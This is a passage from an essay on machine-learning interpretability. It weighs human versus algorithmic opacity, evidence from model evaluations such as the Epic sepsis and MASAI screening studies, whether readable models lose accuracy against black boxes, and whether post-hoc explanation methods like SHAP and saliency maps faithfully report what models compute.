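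But people can only run the comparisons they think of. Few analysts would look for the loan network's upper limit on income, and comparing men with women would not reveal it, but anyone who reads the rule sees it immediately. The researchers who rejected the pneumonia networks were worried about such unsuspected faults.

People also want explanations for purposes that have little to do with accuracy. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opacity can threaten people's autonomy even when an algorithm does its task excellently. The same holds when a human carries out the procedure. This fits the earlier claim that people need reasons in order to plan their lives and contest decisions, a need that no accuracy figure can satisfy.

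### Are people any easier to see through?

Defenders of black boxes often reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument as two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the demand that it be more transparent is mistaken.

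An experiment described in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) supports the first premise. People chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected, and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Other people may not understand our decisions any better than we do. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

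Zerilli's group therefore wants explanations of algorithms to resemble those we accept from people. We explain a loan officer's refusal by what she believed and wanted, such as her belief that the applicant could not repay. We don't ask about her neurons, and the group thinks we should not normally ask about a program's inner architecture either.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human decisions can vary. It analysed 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release people on a personal bond or require cash bail. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under. The researchers could match cases only on the court's data,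 so some of the disagreement may come from facts missing from those data, but a defendant's freedom still seems to have depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty.

Peters replies that giving reasons can change what people do next. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because his income was unstable. Even if she made up this reason after deciding, she may feel bound to treat unstable incomes the same way, and a colleague can hold her to it. Her stated reason then becomes a better guide to her later decisions. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the network it describes. Peters claims only that giving reasons makes people more transparent in some cases.

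Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. He thinks human opacity is stable, uniform and fairly safe, because human minds evolved slowly and we have long experience of their failings. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may fail in ways nobody has seen before, including new forms of discrimination that are harder to detect. The Texas figures suggest that human judgement is less uniform than Hill claims, but he needs only the weaker claim that people's errors are more familiar, which is plausible.

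Institutions have also had time to build safeguards around human decision-makers. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists written criteria, unconscious bias training and panel decisions. People can also answer questions on the record. Manchanda and colleagues found that between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any good simple model of that magistrate. They read the records for a sample of these cases and traced every one to a data error, charges elsewhere that the dataset omitted, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned. The reasons the magistrates gave may not have been the real causes, but they gave a lawyer something specific to dispute.

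Wood and Rebera add that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. A bank can dismiss a loan officer who keeps ignoring its rules, and a court can hold the bank liable. Putting a person in charge of a network preserves this advantage only if she can actually intervene. Wood and Rebera warn that she may not understand the system well enough, may have too little time, or may defer to it.

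The number of people a single error affects matters too. If 21 magistrates share 21,000 cases equally and one of them is unreasonably harsh on young people, that magistrate handles only 1,000 of the cases, and the other 20 provide a comparison. If a court used one model with the same fault, every young defendant would be treated too harshly, and there would be no other decision-maker to compare it with. But developers can correct the model once for everybody, which nobody can do with 21 magistrates. Using one model therefore makes testing and correction more valuable, and human inconsistency does not justify neglecting either.

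### Problems that nobody can fully specify

Burkart and Huber think that criminal risk assessment needs explanations and aircraft collision avoidance does not. They draw on the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who hold that explanations are necessary when a problem is incomplete, meaning that people can't put everything that matters into the model. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which mathematics can handle. For example, if a program gives defendants a 73 per cent risk of arrest, researchers can check whether about 73 of every 100 are arrested.

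Engineers who test a collision avoidance system count its failures, which are what passengers care about. In criminal risk assessment, more test cases would make the 73 per cent figure more precise, but even perfect figures would not settle the hardest questions. People would still have to decide how high a risk justifies keeping someone in jail, whether an arrest is good evidence of a crime, and which differences in error rates are unfair.

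Burkart and Huber mention a second source of incompleteness. If developers cannot test a system under the full conditions of its use, they can't be sure that their test environment resembles the real one. This problem also affects medicine, even in tasks where the right answer is clear. London's argument is strongest when a hospital has tested the model on patients like its own and can later find out whether a prediction was right.

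Accuracy is an insufficient measure under this condition, but an explanation doesn't necessarily provide what is missing. A court with no agreed standard of fairness will not get one from a list of the factors that raised a defendant's score. The list can help people notice that the model uses something they object to, but they still have to decide among themselves whether to allow it.

### What an adequate test involves

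London would allow a model only for specified tasks on which researchers have shown it is accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. The task has to be specific enough to test, such as detecting pneumonia in adults who come to the emergency department, rather than something as vague as helping with chest X-rays.

Developers usually first test a model on data they have set aside from their own. Those cases come from the same hospitals as the training data, so they share the same machines, habits and recording errors. London therefore wants tests on several datasets that reflect the variety of places where people will use the model, and tests that find the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down.

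Results for separate groups are also essential. Suppose a bank tests the loan network on 1,000 past borrowers, 50 of whom had no debt and an income above 1.5. If all 50 repaid but the network predicted that they would not, and it was right about everyone else, its accuracy is 95 per cent overall and zero for those 50. A perfect result for only 30 people is weak evidence that a model is safe for their group, because a model that is wrong about one person in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 30 cases.

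London wants the system tested in a prospective trial before routine use. The trial follows new patients and compares the system with standard care, so it measures what happens to patients, including when doctors ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Monitoring has to continue after the trial because patients and treatments change. The monitoring data can be hard to interpret, since a warning that leads to successful treatment may look like a false alarm.

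Someone other than the vendor should be able to repeat the checks. To allow this, the hospital or bank has to record which version of the model it used, what data went in, what came out and what staff did next. Without these records, an auditor who finds a wrong decision cannot tell whether the error came from the data, the model or the staff.

### Two systems that passed their first tests

In a 2018 study of chest X-rays in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues showed how testing a network at the hospitals that supplied its training images can mislead. They used about 158,000 images from three American institutions. In one experiment, they trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH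 images.

The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The researchers also calculated that ranking the images from the first two institutions only by where they came from would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily use this shortcut, because networks trained to identify an image's institution were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

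Patients in Indiana may also have differed in other ways, so hospital cues may not explain the whole drop. Only three of the study's five comparisons showed a clear loss at outside hospitals. But a buyer who saw only the 0.931 would have expected far too much of the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works elsewhere and that doctors use it well. The X-ray study supports the first concern, because nobody could tell from the network's weights where it would fail, and the researchers had to test it at another institution.

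A model for predicting sepsis had a similar problem on a much larger scale. The software company Epic supplied it with its hospital records system, and hundreds of American hospitals had access to it. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63, and the results at a typical alert setting were poor:

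| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. It was a form of logistic regression, which auditors can normally read, although Epic kept the details proprietary. Using a readable type of model did not prevent the failure. The Michigan team found the failure by comparing alerts with outcomes, as London would recommend, but only after many hospitals had adopted the model.

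### A trial with 100,000 women

More recent evidence shows that an opaque system can meet a much higher standard. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a neural network first rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

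In results published in 2025, screening with the network found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The network could still have been missing dangerous cancers while finding more harmless ones, so the researchers also counted the cancers that women developed between screenings. In 2026 they reported about 1.6 of these per 1,000 women with the network and 1.8 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the results were enough to conclude that screening with the network was not meaningfully worse.

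Nobody had to follow the network's calculations to establish this. The result covers one product in one country's screening programme, for women who joined in 2021 and 2022, with radiologists still reading every scan. A vendor that has since changed its network needs new evidence that the result still holds.

A bank could run a comparable test by lending to a random sample of the people its network would refuse. If it lent to 200 debt-free people with incomes above 1.5 and nearly all of them repaid, it would learn that the upper limit was a mistake. The bank would lose some money on the borrowers who defaulted. It could then correct the network for future customers, but the applicants it had already refused would still not know why.

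## Whether readable models are less accurate

A bank can test a readable model and a neural network on the same borrowers to measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the readable one. People on opposite sides of the black-box debate tend to expect very different results. Burkart and Huber open their survey by describing neural networks as highly accurate but opaque, but later add that modellers can achieve both accuracy and interpretability if they aim for both from the start. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between the two.

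The dispute is about accuracy on new cases, since restricting the choice of models can never improve the fit to the training data. For any task, the gap is the accuracy of the best known black box minus that of the best known readable model, both measured on cases not used in training. If the trade-off were necessary, the gap would be positive for every task. Rudin claims that it is often insignificant when the data come in columns with a natural meaning and an analyst has prepared them properly. Because her claim is about what often happens, a single dataset can neither refute nor confirm it.

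### The DARPA chart

In August 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement contained a chart that researchers have copied many times since. The chart plots performance against explainability. Neural networks are at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees are at the opposite end, and the other methods form a smooth slope between them.

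Rudin points out that this chart is not based on data. Its axes have no units, and it does not refer to any dataset. Drawing a real one would require choosing a dataset, running every method on it and measuring explainability, and each of these choices could change the result. For example, a comparison between a deep network from 2018 and CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, would partly measure 34 years of progress in algorithms. An analyst can also produce a slope by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops. The chart is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, although one may still exist.

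### Many good models for the same data

Rudin's theory that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one builds on the work of the statistician Leo Breiman. He called the abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models *f* in a family that satisfy

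$$E(f) \le E(h^*) + \theta$$

Here *E* is the average error on the training data, *h\** is the model with the lowest error, and *θ* is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. If the best model gets 27 per cent of cases wrong and *θ* is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 28 per cent wrong.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric argument that a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. Each model is a point, and models with similar predictions lie close together. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance *δ*. It then fits as many balls of radius *δ* as possible into the Rashomon set, with their centres at least 2*δ* apart so that they don't overlap. Each ball has a good model at its centre and, by the assumption, a simple model inside it. If 50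 balls fit, the set contains at least 50 simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Rudin and colleagues defend it for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones quite well as long as the deeper ones have not memorised their training data. They report that on tabular data a single tree about five levels deep can often match boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. But "nearly as accurate" still allows a loss of accuracy of up to *θ*. A bank that decides on 100,000 applications would make 1,000 more mistakes for each percentage point of accuracy it lost. The argument therefore limits how much accuracy a readable model gives up, but does not show that the loss is zero.

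Rashomon sets seem to be large mainly where outcomes are noisy, that is, not determined by the inputs. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this to how analysts respond to noise. Suppose 100 loan applicants are identical in every relevant respect, and 70 repay. A simple model that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70 times. A complex model might pick out the 30 defaulters by the last digits of their phone numbers and be right 100 times. But those digits don't help predict whether new applicants will repay. If the complex model predicts repayment for a random 70 per cent of new applicants, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time, while the simple model will still be right 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who notices this drop will switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share of the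 models do about as well as the best.

For this reason, Rudin and colleagues expect complex models to have no advantage in predicting whether someone will commit a crime or default on a loan months or years later. Before starting the hard search for a readable model, an analyst can compare how several very different standard methods score on new cases. If the scores are similar, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worth the effort.

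### Where the argument fails

Rudin and colleagues say that the Rashomon set can be tiny if a complicated function determines every label without noise. Suppose, for example, that a model has to tell from two coordinates whether a point lies on a black or a white square of a chessboard. A decision tree that compares one coordinate at a time with a cut-off needs 64 endpoints to classify every square correctly. With eight endpoints, it can classify at most 36 of the 64 squares correctly, which is little better than guessing.

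Surrogate models have the same difficulty, because they are trained to match the network's output, which contains no noise. A small tree that imitates a network has to reproduce every variation in the network's predictions, including those caused by chance patterns in the training data. The tree might therefore imitate the network badly even though another tree of the same size, trained directly on the repayment records, predicts repayment as well as the network does. An inaccurate surrogate does not show that a bank needs the network.

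The argument from noise should also weaken as datasets grow. A complex model trained on half a million cases is less likely to fit noise than one trained on a thousand, and it can learn intricate patterns that could not be detected in the smaller dataset.

### Manholes and credit histories

Rudin came to doubt the trade-off while working on a large project to predict failures in New York's power grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and dropping false assumptions about how the records were produced. The most accurate models they found were short ones with meaningful inputs.

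She gives no figure for the larger gain. A defender of black boxes could also argue that the team could have used the readable models to clean the data, then trained a network on the clean version. Explanations of a black box can expose bad data too, as happened with the printed labels on the COVID-19 scans. Still, the example shows that a comparison on fixed data can underrate readable models because it leaves out what people learn from reading them.

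The credit-scoring company FICO provided a more public test in 2018. Together with Google and several universities, it set up a competition in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a special prize for it. Rudin and colleagues later compared several methods on the same data, which describe each person's credit history in 23 columns:

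| Model | Usual view | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | opaque | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | opaque | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | opaque | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | readable | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | readable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | readable | 72.4% | 0.791 |

A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72 per cent. Most of these accuracies are uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the ranking could easily change, but the opaque models clearly have no lead.

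The models reached these similar scores in different ways. The researchers measured how much each model depended on a column by scrambling the column's values and recording how much the error rose. Scrambling an outside estimate of risk raised the error by 18 per cent for the boosted trees but by only 1 per cent for the two-layer additive model. Scrambling the share of available credit that people were using raised it by 23 per cent for logistic regression and not at all for the additive model. Someone who uses just one of these models to explain default may therefore mistake a quirk of that model for a fact about borrowers.

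The FICO data are close to ideal for Rudin's case. The organisers had reduced each credit history to meaningful columns, including an estimate of risk. The people in the data were also especially hard to predict, so no method got far beyond 70 per cent accuracy. The argument from noise implies that the accuracy gap should vanish on data like these, so the result supports that argument but is little evidence about cleaner or larger datasets.

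### Tables on which black boxes win

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tests readable and opaque models on seven public datasets. It scores them by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and gives every class equal weight. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Task | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network | XGBoost |
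|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| High or low income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Rating cars | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 |

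The best opaque model beats both readable ones on every dataset. On credit risk its lead is only 0.015, which could be chance, because the standard deviations in these experiments go up to 0.032. Chance cannot plausibly explain its leads of almost 0.1 on forests and 0.19 on gestures. We would expect the Rashomon argument to be weak for the car ratings, which contain no noise because they come from a fixed scheme that people wrote down, and for the forest data, which are by far the largest set.

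The table has no additive models, and no trees from the newer programs that search for the best tree of a given size. Including these models might narrow the gaps. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree good enough for the Rashomon set, even when researchers run it repeatedly on different parts of the data.

A newer kind of network may widen the gap again. In *Nature* in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It takes the solved examples and unsolved cases from a new table and predicts the answers without further training. They reported that on classification tasks with up to 10,000 examples, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Small tables are common in medicine, so this is a serious challenge to Rudin's view. But the headline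 scores are scaled between the worst and best methods on each dataset, so a big lead may correspond to a small difference in accuracy. The result also doesn't show how TabPFN would compare with the best modern readable models on noisy data such as FICO's.

Other large comparisons support Rudin's view. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues that focused on additive models and found strong evidence against the trade-off. Rudin and colleagues add that most methods do about equally well on ordinary tables, so researchers who wanted to study differences between algorithms had to assemble a special collection of "hard" ones.

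*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Boosted additive models and a method that searches for short formulas were usually the most accurate at predicting quantities. No method was reliably better than the rest at sorting cases into two classes, and the researchers could not predict from a dataset's properties which method would do best. An analyst who tries just one readable method may therefore blame readability for a loss of accuracy that another readable method would have avoided. Trying several takes time, especially because methods that search for very short models train much more slowly.

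Most of these comparisons come from researchers with their own method to promote, including Rudin's group and Elhadri's. Rudin observes that reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which gives researchers a reason to tune rival methods badly or leave out datasets on which their own method does poorly. She is criticising papers that favour complex models, but her criticism applies equally to papers that favour readable ones.

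### Images, speech and text

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal for images and speech, where a single pixel or millisecond of sound means nothing by itself, and that deep networks brought large gains in both. She hopes to make the networks themselves more readable.

Her group's prototype networks, which identify birds, are one attempt. Rudin says they are about as accurate as the networks they are based on, though harder to train. When Chaofan Chen and colleagues tested them on 200 species of bird in 2019, their accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary networks.

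In the concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented in 2020, a network first estimates features that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the narrowing of a knee joint, and then works out its answer from these alone. On knee X-rays, these models were no less accurate than ordinary networks. On birds, they named the wrong species about 20 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for an ordinary network. People also had to label the features in the training images. A doctor who disagrees with the estimate for the knee joint can correct it and see how the answer changes, but she still can't follow how the network got from the pixels to that estimate.

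Rudin and colleagues would allow black boxes for some image tasks, such as outlining an organ on a scan, where nobody needs a reason for the result. They would also allow them where a model is 100 per cent accurate, and give lesion detection as an example. The second exception is of limited use because no finite test can establish perfect accuracy.

Text is an intermediate case. Only large language models can hold a conversation, but much simpler models are enough for some other tasks. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) revisited a study that had used an older method and a linear model to predict facts about college applicants from 238,892 admissions essays. Newer and more opaque techniques did not do meaningfully better. Essays only loosely reflect their writers' circumstances, so noise may again be limiting every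 method.

### What counts as readable

The size of the gap also depends on which models we count as readable. Elhadri and colleagues compared other people's methods and also built a network called XNNTab, which they describe as fully interpretable. XNNTab converts its hidden values into a longer list of features, only some of which are active for any one case. A separate program then looks for a short rule to describe the cases that activate each feature most strongly. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

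On the gestures dataset, XNNTab scored 0.634, almost the same as XGBoost's 0.638. If we accept XNNTab as readable, the gap on that dataset falls from 0.19 to 0.004. But an average prediction uses 32 active features, whose rules have about 2.8 conditions each, so a reader would have to check some 90 conditions. In the examples from the income data, the rules also cover only 24 to 82 per cent of the cases they are supposed to describe. XNNTab would do badly on Lipton's test of whether a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. If we therefore don't count it as readable, the gap would remain 0.19.

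*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares interpretability to the length of the shortest description of a model. This is more precise than a general sense of simplicity, but the length depends on the language used for the description. The chessboard needs a tree with 64 endpoints, yet one sentence describes it completely: a square's colour depends on whether the sum of its row and column numbers is even. A comparison would therefore find a huge gap between readable and opaque models if it allowed only trees, but no gap if it also allowed arithmetic.

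Gambhir and colleagues say that interpretability trades off against expressivity, the range of functions a family of models can represent. This differs from a trade-off against accuracy, because a larger family can represent more patterns but predicts better only if those patterns exist and the data are good enough to reveal them.

A model's readability also depends on its inputs. Burkart and Huber cite Lipton's point that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network. A bank could write a short formula whose only input is a "stability index" calculated from 200 columns of data. The formula would be easy to read, but an applicant couldn't tell why he was refused without knowing how the index was calculated.

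### A test for one use

A bank can't learn from averages over hundreds of datasets whether it needs a neural network, so it has to compare models on its own task. Rudin and colleagues recommend that analysts find out how well black boxes do, then try to match that with several modern readable methods. For a fair comparison, the bank should put similar effort into tuning both kinds of model. If a readable model exposes an error in the data, the bank should also retrain the network on the corrected data. Before seeing any results, it should check with its credit officers that they can use readable models of the proposed size, and decide how much accuracy it would give up for one.

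The test also needs enough cases. Suppose the bank tries a network and a small tree on 10,000 later borrowers. The network alone is right about 350, the tree alone is right about 250, and both are right or both are wrong about the rest. The network leads by 100 borrowers, or one percentage point. The standard error of this lead is roughly the square root of 350 + 250, or about 24 borrowers, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. With 1,000 borrowers and the same proportions, it would run from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, and the bank couldn't tell which model was better. Many published comparisons use datasets of about that size, so a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small.

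Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, but a default may cost the bank far more than refusing a borrower who would have repaid. The bank should therefore compare the losses from each kind of error, and check whether the tree's extra mistakes fall mainly on one group of people. To include people it would normally refuse in these checks, it would again have to lend to some of them at random. If the bank had decided beforehand to give up at most one percentage point of accuracy, an interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points would not show whether the tree meets that limit, and the bank would need to test the models on more borrowers before choosing.

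## Whether explanations report what the model computed

A bank that keeps its neural network has to get explanations from a separate program such as SHAP or, if the network is a language model, from the text the model writes about its own answer. Such an explanation can be clear and convincing and still describe a calculation that never took place. Checking for this is harder than checking the network's accuracy, because the bank's files show who repaid but contain no correct explanation to compare with the one the applicant received.

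To test whether an explanation reports what the model computed, researchers usually change something that should matter, such as an input, the network's weights or a sentence in the question, and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

### The same decisions for different reasons

Suppose the bank's file also lists the district where each applicant lives, which the loan network does not use. By coincidence, everyone on file who meets the network's conditions on income and debt lives in the north of the city, and everyone else lives in the south. An analyst who fits a surrogate model to the network's decisions might get the rule "approve people from the north". The rule matches the network's decision for every applicant on file, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, but it is not faithful because it relies on an input the network does not use. A refused applicant who believed the rule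 might move to the north of the city, which would not change the network's decision.

The analyst can show that the surrogate's rule differs from the network's by inventing an applicant. She takes the man with an income of 2 and no debt, changes his district from south to north, and runs the network again. His score is still 1, so the network still refuses him, but the surrogate now approves him. She will try this only if she thinks to separate two things that always go together in the file. The surrogate in Rudin's example, which predicts arrest from race, has the same fault.

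Models trained on real data often use different inputs to reach the same decisions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. The study ranked each model's inputs by their Shapley values and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the comparisons. In one illustration, boosted trees and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason given is prior convictions for the trees and age for the regression.

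Two models based on decision trees usually gave similar rankings. Rankings from trees and linear models differed much more, because in a linear model the effect of one input cannot depend on another. Each set of Shapley values may therefore be faithful to its own model. The 35.4 per cent figure comes from a single-author preprint and depends on the chosen threshold. Whatever the exact figure, a bank that decides with boosted trees cannot take its explanations from a logistic regression, even when both models refuse the same applicant.

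### Scrambling the network

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using a network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers closest to the output, and after each stage compared new heat maps with the originals.

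The maps of plain slopes and those from Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. But the maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods cannot help find faults in a network, since they produce the same picture for a network that has learned nothing.

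The loan network shows how an explanation method can ignore some of a model's weights. At an income of 2, unit *a* contributes +2 to the slope for income and unit *b* contributes −3, so the slope is −1. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the score in the same way, but replaces negative values with zero at each hidden unit, which produces cleaner pictures. This removes the −3, so the result for income is +2, which has the wrong sign. The result would still be +2 if the weight on *b* were −30.

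Some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, multiply the slope by the input or do something close to it. After researchers scrambled many of a network's layers, people could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map of a photograph, although the signs of the numbers were no longer related to the original ones. The bird remained visible because the multiplication carried it over from the photograph. If a white digit stands on a black background and black counts as zero, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the map always shows the digit. For the same reason, an applicant without debt gets a contribution of zero for debt from any network.

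In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 3. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its heat maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. A doctor who sees the outline of a tumour highlighted may therefore take it as evidence that the network found the tumour, when the map may only show edges in the scan. Rudin complains that researchers make this mistake easier by showing only the map for the correct label, because readers then can't check whether the maps for the wrong labels look the same.

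*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a randomized one may both produce maps of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects and trained the network to name only one. The maps then highlighted the object the network was trained to name and looked different from the maps of a randomized network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as plain gradients did.

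The reply is fair, and it means the original test cannot rank the methods. But passing shows little about whether a method is accurate, because a map can show the right object and still be wrong about its effect, as in our calculation for the loan network. Adebayo's group claimed only to have a way of ruling methods out.

### Six methods and one prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one method indicated that a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusal and another that it pushed the model towards approval.

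Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on tables, news articles and photographs. On the COMPAS data, which have seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite order for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which inputs belonged in the top five, but any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10 per cent of the time. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

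In a separate online study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Defenders of the methods reply that the methods disagree because they calculate different things. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the differences to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the size of the neighbourhood, and what it means for an input to be absent. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, and propose a checklist for researchers to report these choices. Krishna's results fit this reply well. On tabular data, plain slopes agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes, and slopes multiplied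 by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The three true answers the bank could give its applicant differed for the same reason.

But the reply goes too far if it treats every method as equally good for every purpose. Suppose a model's score is simply the applicant's income. The average income is 1 and this applicant's is 3, so the difference to explain is 2. The data also include the tax each person paid, which rises in step with income but which the model does not use. One version of Shapley values fills in a missing input with values from other people, ignoring the applicant's other inputs. It gives income 2 and tax 0. Another version fills in what we would expect given the inputs we know. Since income can be worked out from tax, this version gives income 1 and tax 1. An auditor who wants to know which columns reveal the score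 may prefer the second version, but if she wants to know which columns the model used, she needs the first, because it gives tax 0.

Ways of reducing disagreement have the same limitation. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the possible inputs into regions where individual inputs interact as little as possible, so that the methods give similar results. For our applicant, the methods would then agree that more income lowers the score, but this result would not cover incomes below 1. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that methods meeting the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar attributions, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

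### Explanations that change

Leonelli objects that post-hoc explanations are unstable. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation even though the prediction stays the same, and he considers this unavoidable when a simple surrogate approximates a complicated function. But sometimes the explanation changes because the model's response to the input changes. Two debt-free applicants with incomes of 0.99 and 1.01 have scores of 1.98 and 1.99, but the slope for income is +2 for the first and −1 for the second. Both slopes are correct, because unit *b* switches on at an income of 1. A method that gave both applicants the same slope would be more stable but less faithful to the model.

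A similar problem arises when a bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. The random numbers used in training can affect which of these inputs a model relies on. In their credit model example, SHAP might rank income first in about half of 20 training runs and the debt ratio first in the other half. They prove that in such cases no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and also order every pair of inputs. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

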